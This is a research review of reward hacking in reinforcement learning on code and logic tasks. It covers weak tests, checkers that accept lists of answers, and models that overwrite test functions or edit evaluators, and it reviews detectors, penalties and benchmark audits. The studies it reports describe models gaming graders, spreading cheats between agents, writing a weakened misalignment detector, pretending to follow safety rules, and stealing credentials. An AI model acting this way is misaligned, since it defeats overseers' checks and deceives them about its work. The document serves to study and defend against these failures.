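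On the held-out tasks, the difference shrank to 0.20 points in favor of the models trained on the extra tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. Five other ways of calculating the bound gave 0.70 to 1.07 points, so the result met the criterion comfortably. But with or without the extra tests, training improved the models by only about 2 points on average on these tasks, and a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that. The runs were also small despite their 400 steps. Zhang's totals imply 16 programs per step, enough for two tasks, so each run came back to a given task only about three times.

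### Errors in the extra tests

A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones may still be correct, because some of the extra tests are faulty. In one task, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The expected answers come from running the dataset's reference solution, which has a bug that overwrites the running maximum instead of keeping the larger value. As a result, 48 of the task's 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0, but the right answer is 1. Another task specifies that the input will be an integer, but three of its extra tests supply floating-point numbers, which crash programs that assume an integer.

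Zhang first tried twice to estimate the share of truly wrong programs from small hand-checked samples, and failed both times. In the first sample, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. In the second, closer inspection overturned the label on 6 of 20 programs that the procedure had labelled wrong. Zhang then wrote explicit rules for the known test faults and applied them to all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs. As the rules became more complete, the share of confirmed wrong code fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and finally to 47.57%.

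That last figure has a wide uncertainty interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the false positives cluster in a few tasks. The share was 45.37% for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for the Llama model, whose programs Zhang examined least thoroughly. Qwen's share means that about 4.2 of its 8.8 points of false reward went to programs with confirmed bugs. Most of the rest went to programs that failed because of a faulty extra test, an ambiguous task description or a time limit.

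### Predicting false rewards before training

Zhang also tested whether a small audit could locate the false rewards before training. The audit sampled 16 programs per task from the base policy and ran both sets of tests on them. A task's *leakiness* is the share of programs that fail the extra tests, among those that pass the original ones. For example, if 10 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4.

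The audit predicted well which tasks would produce false rewards. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between leakiness and the later share of false positives among rewarded programs was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Controlling for task difficulty barely changed the correlation, which was 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models. On the 77 training tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

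Sampling 16 programs per task still misses many weak tests. The training runs produced false positives on 74 tasks that had looked clean in the audit, although these added little to the total. A clean result is weakest as evidence on hard tasks, where fewer programs pass the original tests. If only four of the 16 pass and none is a false positive, the true leakiness could still be as high as 0.60.

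Zhang estimated from the existing runs that fixing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false rewards, but did not train a model on the repaired suites. Some tasks rank near the top for false rewards because of faults in the extra tests, so the oracle would need repairs as well as the grader.

### Selection or learned exploitation

False rewards during training have two possible explanations. One is *selection*, in which the model already writes the wrong programs before training, and the weak tests reward them along with the correct ones. The other is *learned exploitation*, in which training makes such programs a growing share of the rewarded programs or leads the model to new ways of passing the tests. Zhang concludes that selection fits these runs better.

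The main evidence is that the share of false positives among passing programs stayed flat. It was 15.3% in the audit, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On nine of the 11 tasks with persistent false positives that Zhang examined, false positives from untrained models showed the same characteristic wrong output at least as often as those from trained models. On the task with the largest persistent group, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, whereas a model that had learned one trick would probably have produced repeats.

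The errors existed before training, but this is limited evidence, because the base policy in the arithmetic experiments also used the trigger words and training still made them more common. The argument therefore depends mostly on the flat share.

The result is also slightly surprising, because the training signal favoured wrong programs in some groups. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to wrong code. In groups with both correct programs and false positives, the two received the same advantage.

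One likely reason for the lack of growth is that each mistake earns reward on only one task. Rewarding a program that mishandles empty strings in one exercise does little to help the model pass the next. These mistakes are also no easier to produce than correct solutions, since they come from honest attempts that went slightly wrong. The model saw each task only about three times, so it had little opportunity to memorize which mistake passed on which task.

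Zhang ran new 800-step training runs of the DeepSeek and Llama models, with three seeds per reward, to check whether growth would appear later. The share of groups in which only wrong programs passed did not grow in either model. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because the statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama runs were noisier and would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time. Both models trained on the same 250 tasks as before, so the longer runs are weak evidence about larger models or other kinds of task.

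Zhang also checked for harm on some tasks that the average might hide. On 47 held-out tasks with leaky original tests, the Qwen models trained on the original tests ended 1.60 points behind, while for DeepSeek, training on the original tests ended 1.39 points ahead. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and five tasks account for 60% of the Qwen gap, so the gap is not good evidence of harm.

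### Stronger tests for repairing real software

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a larger model and longer tasks, and this time weak tests clearly did harm. The model receives a report of a problem in a real software project and must fix the code, and the project's tests determine whether it gets the reward. To find weak tests, a language-model agent wrote plausible but wrong fixes and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 of 17,861 tasks, a wrong fix earned the full reward. In one case, the only test of the new behaviour called the repaired function without checking the result.

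The same language model then strengthened the tests for most of these tasks. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. They measured progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in other projects, where the model scored 47.4% before this training. It reached 59.1% after 200 steps with the stronger tests. With the original tests, it never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

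The model trained with the original tests learned less than the one trained with the stronger tests, but its training records made it appear to learn faster. Liu and colleagues retired a task once all eight attempts in a group had passed. By step 250, they had retired 40.9% of the tasks in the run with the original tests and only 29.0% in the run with the stronger ones.

This result conflicts with Zhang's less than it first appears to. The 3.6-point lead is about 30% of the model's gain from training on the stronger tests. In Zhang's experiment, a 30% loss would have been about 0.6 points, which is within the upper bound of 0.75, so Zhang's runs may have improved the models too little to reveal a loss of the same relative size. The proportion of weak tests also differed. Liu and colleagues chose only tasks that the agent had judged too easy to pass, whereas Zhang's audit found leaks in fewer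 than a third of the training tasks.

Weak tests could lower accuracy here even if the model does not exploit them more as training proceeds. If eight attempts pass and some are wrong, the task is dropped from training before the model has learned to solve it. Liu and colleagues did not determine which wrong fixes the trained model used, so this explanation is untested. Most of their comparisons also rest on a single run. They confirmed that each strengthened set of tests accepts the reference solution and rejects the unrepaired code, but they ran the further check that a particular wrong fix now fails on only 20 tasks.

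### A logic checker that accepts lists

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a checker with the same error on every task. Each puzzle in their benchmark, SLR-Bench, describes a set of trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

The checker is a deterministic logic program that applies the submitted rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts the rule if every label is correct. Helff and colleagues call this *extensional* verification. A list of the eastbound trains by name also produces the correct labels, even though it contains no general rule and would be useless for a new train. The checker makes no logical mistake in accepting the list, but it doesn't test whether the answer generalizes.

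Their remedy is an *isomorphic* check, which gives every train and car a new name, leaves their colours and other attributes unchanged, and applies the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names matches nothing. An answer that passes the original check but fails this one counts as a shortcut. The isomorphic check doesn't rule out every form of memorization, because a long "rule" that picks out each eastbound train by its exact combination of attributes would still pass.

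Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps, one rewarded using the extensional check and the other using the isomorphic check, with a maximum reward of 10. In the extensional run, the extensional and isomorphic scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the difference is large and the only change was the check.

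They also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles, using the isomorphic check as the oracle. The results for GPT-5 Nano show how much the error depends on difficulty:

| Difficulty | Genuine rules | Shortcuts | Share of accepted answers that are shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Easy | 74% | 15% | 17% |
| Medium | 12% | 59% | 83% |
| Hard | 3% | 74% | 96% |

An audit of the checker on basic puzzles would have found no problem. On the hard puzzles, almost every answer the checker accepted was a shortcut, and the model's apparent accuracy was higher than on the medium puzzles (77% against 71%). Some shortcuts were harder to spot than a plain list. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, but its conditions only named particular cars.

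More reasoning sometimes produced more shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high, and its share of genuine rules also rose, from 55% to 80%. Helff and colleagues suggest that extra computing lets a model search through more strategies, including ones that exploit the checker. But shortcuts didn't always keep increasing with effort. The *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which applies the same test to more models, lists two whose shortcuts rose at medium effort and fell at high effort. GPT-5 Nano produced 70, 368 and 325 at the three levels, and GPT-OSS 120B produced 4, 57 and 11.

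The leaderboard also weakens the paper's claim about where shortcuts come from. Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only in models trained with RLVR and concluded that they are specific to such models. But 30 of the leaderboard's 56 entries show none, including reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. RLVR may be necessary to produce shortcuts, but it is clearly not sufficient. Helff and colleagues could also only presume how developers had trained the closed models.

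The paper also compares OLMo-3 32B, which took no shortcuts, with OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning and took 13 in 1,000. This fits the paper's account, but 13 is a small number, and the newer model was also much worse at the basic puzzles (81% against 99%).

### Why the outcomes differ

Gupta and Joshi classify the MBPP errors as ones the policy cannot exploit and the logic errors as ones it can. The policy found errors easily on MBPP, where about 15% of rewarded programs were false positives from the start. These were harder to reproduce, because a mistake that passes one task's tests usually doesn't help on another. By contrast, listing the trains works on every logic puzzle, so each reward for doing it on one puzzle reinforces a strategy that also earns reward on the others.

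Another result from Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. In one training run, every task let the model look up the correct fix in the project's version history. The share of attempts in which the model tried to access later versions of the code rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200.

The shortcut also has to be easier than solving the task as intended. Listing trains takes almost no reasoning and is most attractive when the model cannot find the rule. Across the models Helff and colleagues tested, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 from the easier half. By contrast, a subtly wrong Python function takes about as much effort to write as a correct one, and Zhang's Qwen model wrote programs that passed both sets of tests half the time.

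Scale and training length could also explain some of the difference. Helff and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, and each run took roughly 3,000 GPU-hours, so their 500 steps are hardly comparable with Zhang's 400. If they had stopped at step 200, they would have seen no gap. A cleaner test would train one model on two versions of the same tasks, one where each test suite has a different gap and one where all the test suites have the same gap.

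The difference also matters for Zhang's audit, which samples the base policy's outputs. The released OLMo-3 7B, a close relative of the model that Helff and colleagues trained, took no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles. An audit of its outputs would have found no fault with the checker, even though a similar model later learned to exploit it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) instead proposes fuzzing the grader before training, which means feeding it many artificial outputs to see which wrong ones it accepts. This can reveal an error that the base policy never triggers, if someone thinks to generate the kind of wrong answer that exposes it.

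## Test code that the model can overwrite

The logic checker's gap worked on every puzzle, but a harness has a wider gap if the program under test can change the test. Some coding environments load the test function and the model's program into the same process, where a later function definition replaces an earlier one with the same name. Others let an agent work in a folder that contains the test files or the scoring script. In both designs, the model's output can disable the check before it runs.

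Gupta and Joshi list the model's access to test code as one of four places where errors enter training, along with wrong reference answers, faulty answer extraction and flaws in the checker. Stronger tests do not help here, because the harness may never run them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies such tampering in software-engineering tasks and also includes changes to expected outputs, test data and the markers that tell a test runner to skip a test.

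When a model can overwrite the test code, the same behaviour earns full reward on every task, however hard. On MBPP, by contrast, a wrong program that passed its own task's tests usually passed no other task's tests, and the share of false positives stayed flat during training.

### A replaced test function on LeetCode

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built a small environment with this flaw. The grader calls a function that contains the test cases, and the prompt mentions only the function's name. If the model's program defines a function with that name, the grader calls the model's version instead. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. A well-formed answer earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. The problem's full test suite, which the model could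 not alter, served as the oracle.

Before training, 0.09% of the model's answers replaced the function or tried to. In every run, wrong answers that passed this way outnumbered correct ones after about 80 to 100 steps. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns reward through a flaw in the grading instead of by doing the task. After training, 79% of answers to new problems were hacks. Another 14% replaced the function even though their solution was correct, so the model tried to replace it in about 93% of its answers, roughly a thousand times as often as before training. When Wong and colleagues trained the same model without the loophole, it hacked about 0% of the time.

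The starting rate and the takeover time happen to be close to those in the first section's worked example. The low starting rate matters most to an auditor, because at 0.09%, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 40% chance of containing no attempts, and one or two would be easy to dismiss.

Wong and colleagues argue against the possibility that the model misunderstood what the function was for, because the behaviour was so rare before training. They also tried a prompt explaining that the function raises an error when a test fails. Training still produced hacking, but in only about 21% of answers. They ran this version only once, and results varied a lot between runs, so it is hard to say how much the wording mattered.

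### Detectors and penalties

Wong and colleagues then tried to prevent the hacking with detectors that flagged suspect answers during training. A *penalty* took away the reward for passing, while *screening* left the flagged answer out of the update. With a perfect detector, the final hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both sets of models also solved more new problems than the model trained without the loophole, an improvement Wong and colleagues could not explain.

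Screening is weaker because an answer that solves the problem and also replaces the test function is still correct. It keeps its reward, which reinforces the replacement along with the solution. Such answers became more common in the screened runs.

When the detector is imperfect, the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the detector catches 90% of hacks. A caught hack gets a reward of 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer, and an uncaught one gets 3.5. The average reward for hacking is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, which is still higher than the reward for an honest wrong answer. In Wong and colleagues' three runs with a 90% accurate detector and this penalty, one model learned to hack.

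A detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a penalty based on it will prevent hacking. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only 80% of the time during training, but the penalty based on it kept hacking at 0%. A language-model judge was right only about half the time, yet it caught 85% to 95% of hacks, and penalties based on it still gave some protection. Its many false alarms made the model learn less about coding.

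*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) uses the same environment to study how large the penalty should be and where to use a limited number of oracle checks. In a group of 16 answers with four hacks and twelve honest failures, catching all four hacks and cutting their reward to 0.5 makes all 16 scores equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. If each hack instead receives 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, it scores as far below a failure as a pass scores above one. Every advantage then has the opposite sign from what it would have had if the oracle had missed the hacks, and the update discourages hacking as strongly as it would have encouraged it.

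Li and colleagues also check the groups with the fewest passes first. GRPO gives a pass the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group, so an uncaught hack does the most damage there. They started from a model that hacked in 24% of its training answers and checked a third of all passes. With the larger penalty, their rule reduced hacking to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order with the same penalty left the hacking rate between 36% and 52%. When a caught hack received only the failure reward, checking the groups with the fewest passes first was no better than checking in random order.

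### Hacks in distillation data

How readily a model hacks also depends on its earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game where the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can change the test or the target instead of solving the problem. An exact check against the original numbers and target serves as the oracle.

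Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by training it on a stronger model's outputs, a form of *distillation*. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these passed only because o4-mini had tampered with the files, which it sometimes did when it could not find an answer. The filter kept these solutions because it used the same faulty test.

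Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the other six on the distillation data before reinforcement learning. All six began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero, but the rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% of answers. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

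Resistance at 1.2% did not always hold at higher concentrations. When 5% of 2,000 solutions were hacks, Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time. That set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original data did, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number. Khalifa and colleagues did not run this test on Llama-3.1-8B, the most resistant model, and could only guess why it resisted.

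The distillation data also influenced which hack a model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no such examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. Some of what the models learned carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a language-model monitor classified 38% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as hacks after reinforcement learning, up from 3% before any of this training. These hacks mostly hard-coded the answers to the visible tests, which was different from the hack rewarded in training.

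Removing the hacks from the distillation data worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy. This remedy requires an oracle only once, before training. A strict instruction not to touch the test also suppressed hacking, but the share of problems solved fell to zero.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty grader, so no single hack works everywhere. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen 3 family tends not to apply hacks to new problems. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, Qwen 3 32B used fewer than 5% of the others unprompted, compared with about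 25% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. But Qwen3-4B learned to hack in every unprotected LeetCode run, so the lack of a universal hack probably contributed to the slow learning too.

### Hacking that fails, recedes and returns

A fall in hacking attempts doesn't reliably mean that the problem has gone away. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems with a similar loophole. For about the first ten steps, many answers replaced the test function, but the models' own solutions failed the new tests, so the attempts earned little reward. The attempts then became less frequent, and until about step 25 the models mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they went back to replacing the function, this time with one that checked nothing. The same pattern occurred with all five random seeds for both models.

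After training, Phi hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. When Wu and Tang tested the models without the loophole, Phi solved only 1.2% of new LeetCode problems and Llama 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for versions trained without the loophole.

Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of honest reward, and two experiments support this. In the first, which used easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama solved fewer and went back to it. In the second, they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10 of the 256 answers per step, hacking returned sooner in both models. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the supply of honest reward without changing the problems.

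Wu and Tang also tested a penalty based on internal activations associated with taking shortcuts, which lowered the final hacking rates to 24.9% for Phi and 15.1% for Llama. They acknowledge that restricting the model's access to the tests is generally simpler.

### Locking the evaluator

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures the effect of such a restriction and the running time it adds. The agents edit the code of a machine-learning project to improve its score on credit-risk prediction, image classification or sentiment analysis. The evaluator, the script that computes the score, is in the same folder. When the evaluator is locked, the harness instead computes the score with a clean copy that the agents can't access.

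Without being told to cheat, the agents tried to tamper with the evaluation in half of the episodes. The tampering corrupted the score in half of all episodes when the script was editable and in none when it was locked. Locking increased the median running time by roughly 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the full set of protections added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and trusted checks that active agents trigger.

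The rate of one half is weak evidence about current agents because the two language models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, were small and already old. The figure also combines two kinds of agent without a breakdown, so one kind could have edited the script every time and the other never. Any edit to the script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. *The Verification Horizon* describes a similar ambiguity in an agent that adds a file to the test folder to reproduce a bug. Locking the evaluator protects the score whatever the agent intended.

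Locking the evaluator protects only the calculation of the score. In scripted attacks, Atinafu and Cohen found that a program could still cheat by reading the test data during training. Stopping this required a separate restriction on file access. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination for coding tasks, in which the harness graded each submitted change in a separate environment and a language-model judge then looked for hacks among the changes that passed. Surveys of published benchmarks still find harnesses without this kind of isolation.

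### Effects beyond the training tasks

Learning to hack rewards can change how a model behaves in other situations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made the model appear aligned in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks.

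The model showed much less misalignment when the training prompt presented hacking as allowed, a method known as *inoculation prompting*. Strict warnings against hacking increased misalignment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to hack does not learn to associate hacking with deception and sabotage.

Inoculation prompting does not stop hacking during training, and the evidence on what happens afterwards is mixed. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, hacking almost disappeared once they removed the prompt. In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs, some models rarely hacked without the prompt, while others hacked almost all the time.

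In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, it stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The model it started from never made such attacks. However, the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, so ordinary alignment tests would have given little warning. The researchers also found no evidence that it sabotaged research, unlike the model in the 2025 study. In a September 2026 assessment of real security incidents involving its models, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

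### Cheating that spreads between agents

A false pass can also influence other agents without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing special code for particular test inputs, and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass. It could do this without editing the test, by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

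In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the automatic check had accepted it. The following results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, which most of the experiments used. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
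| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same cheat less often when the label changed. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Mentioning acceptance had an effect by itself. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

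Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but much less after a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

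The effect on later tasks was less consistent. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

These experiments gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat, because no honest solution could pass. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop other agents from copying them.

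## Test suites in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Most of the false passes described so far occurred in training. Developers also use hidden tests to compare finished models, and many of the coding scores that companies publish with new models have come from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI audited both in 2026 and found many faulty tests, but most of the faults cause correct work to fail. The evidence that agents get credit for wrong work comes from other studies, and some of it is weaker than it first appears.

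### How the benchmarks grade a code change

Each task comes from the history of an open-source project. Someone reported a problem, and a developer fixed it in a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that usually includes new tests. The benchmark gives the agent a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. The agent returns a *patch*, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it.

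Two groups of tests then run on the patched code. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference solution, so they check that the patch fixes the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests, also called regression tests, pass before and after the reference solution is applied, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch earns credit only if it passes every test in both groups.

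SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. OpenAI selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers reviewed each for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its tasks require larger code changes, and their descriptions also list requirements and interfaces.

In both benchmarks, developers wrote each task's tests to confirm one particular fix. They had no reason to make the tests work for every possible fix, so the tests reject some correct fixes and accept some wrong ones.

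A correct patch can fail in SWE-bench Verified when the tests depend on a function name that the issue report doesn't mention. One task is to make the diagram tool in pylint, a code checker, read Python's type hints. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. A patch that solves the problem with differently named code therefore fails with an import error.

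*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incorrect patch that passed a Pro task from the music server Navidrome. The task required recording each album's image files in a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scanning code but never created the column, so the server could not save the scan results. The only graded test checks that a folder scan finds a file called `cover.jpg`. Navidrome's older database tests fail on the patch with a "no such column" error, but the benchmark doesn't run them because its list of regression tests for this task is empty.

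### The audit of tasks that o3 failed

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The review found material faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

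| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't request ("wide" tests) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The pylint task has narrow tests. OpenAI's example of wide tests is a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three problems in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that problem and failed the tests for the other two.

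Narrow and wide tests, which both reject correct work, together account for 54.3% of the audited tasks. The article's summary attributes the full 59.4% to tests that reject correct submissions, although its breakdown leaves the last 5.1% unexplained. The article gives no rate for tests that accept wrong patches. The 59.4% mostly measures rejection of correct work, but *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), which measures how often tests accept wrong patches, cites it as an independent measurement pointing in the same direction.

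The audit could not have measured undeserved passes, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. Suppose o3 fixes a bug properly in half of its 64 attempts, and the tests also accept its wrong patches. It then passes all 64 times, so the task counts as consistently solved and no engineer reviews it. A task was therefore less likely to be audited if its tests reliably accepted wrong patches.

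Tests that reject correct work have the opposite effect because they cause the failures that put a task into the sample. So 59.4% is not a rate for the whole benchmark either. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of Verified, and the audit provides no information about the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently.

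*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, giving two language models each task's description and fail-to-pass tests. It flagged a task as *overspecified* if both models judged that the tests would reject a reasonable correct fix. On held-out tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. On the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

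The pair flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 leaderboard entries had solved and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those entries had solved. An auditor could therefore get almost any rate between these by choosing which tasks to examine. As models improve, they stop failing the fair tasks, so unfair tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

To check their flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so as a control they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference supports the flags, but some of the patches that passed the loosened tests are probably wrong.

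Overspecified tests can also reward memorization. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The code may be correct, but passing the tests depends on knowing the project's history. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

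### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, about five months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew it and estimated that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. Pass rates on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken.

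OpenAI sorted the faults into four main categories: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts and low-coverage tests. The first two are new names for narrow and wide tests. Only low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass, and the two reviews differed most on this category. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in it, while low coverage was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks).

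Both figures may be too low. The reviewers looked only at the 286 flagged tasks, and the filter that flagged them relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it could have missed tasks that every model passes with incorrect solutions.

For each passing patch, Yao and colleagues had an AI agent look for a requirement in the description that the patch violated and write a test for it. The test counted against the patch only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour. They rejected 219 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 751 passing patches on Pro (29.2%) and 61 of 805 on Verified (7.6%).

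OpenAI counted tasks and Yao and colleagues counted patches, so their results can be compared only roughly. GPT-5.6 Sol made two attempts at each task, so the 219 wrong passes must involve at least 110 tasks, or 15% of Pro. That is well above even the engineers' 9.4%. But language models wrote and reviewed the new tests, and some verdicts depend on how an ambiguous task description is read. In one task from the library catalogue Open Library, the patch had to count conflicting records but always reported one conflict. It passed because the graded test contained exactly one. The example in the task description includes "one failure", so Yao and colleagues made no claim about the model's intent and relied on other tests to show that the patch was wrong.

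Scale AI and Reflection AI have since released a revised benchmark, with 391 of the 731 tasks repaired and 89 removed (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). The main fault was an unstated requirement in 141 of these tasks and insufficient tests in only 34. In one of the 34, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. The engineers removed 33 of the 34 instead of writing better tests.

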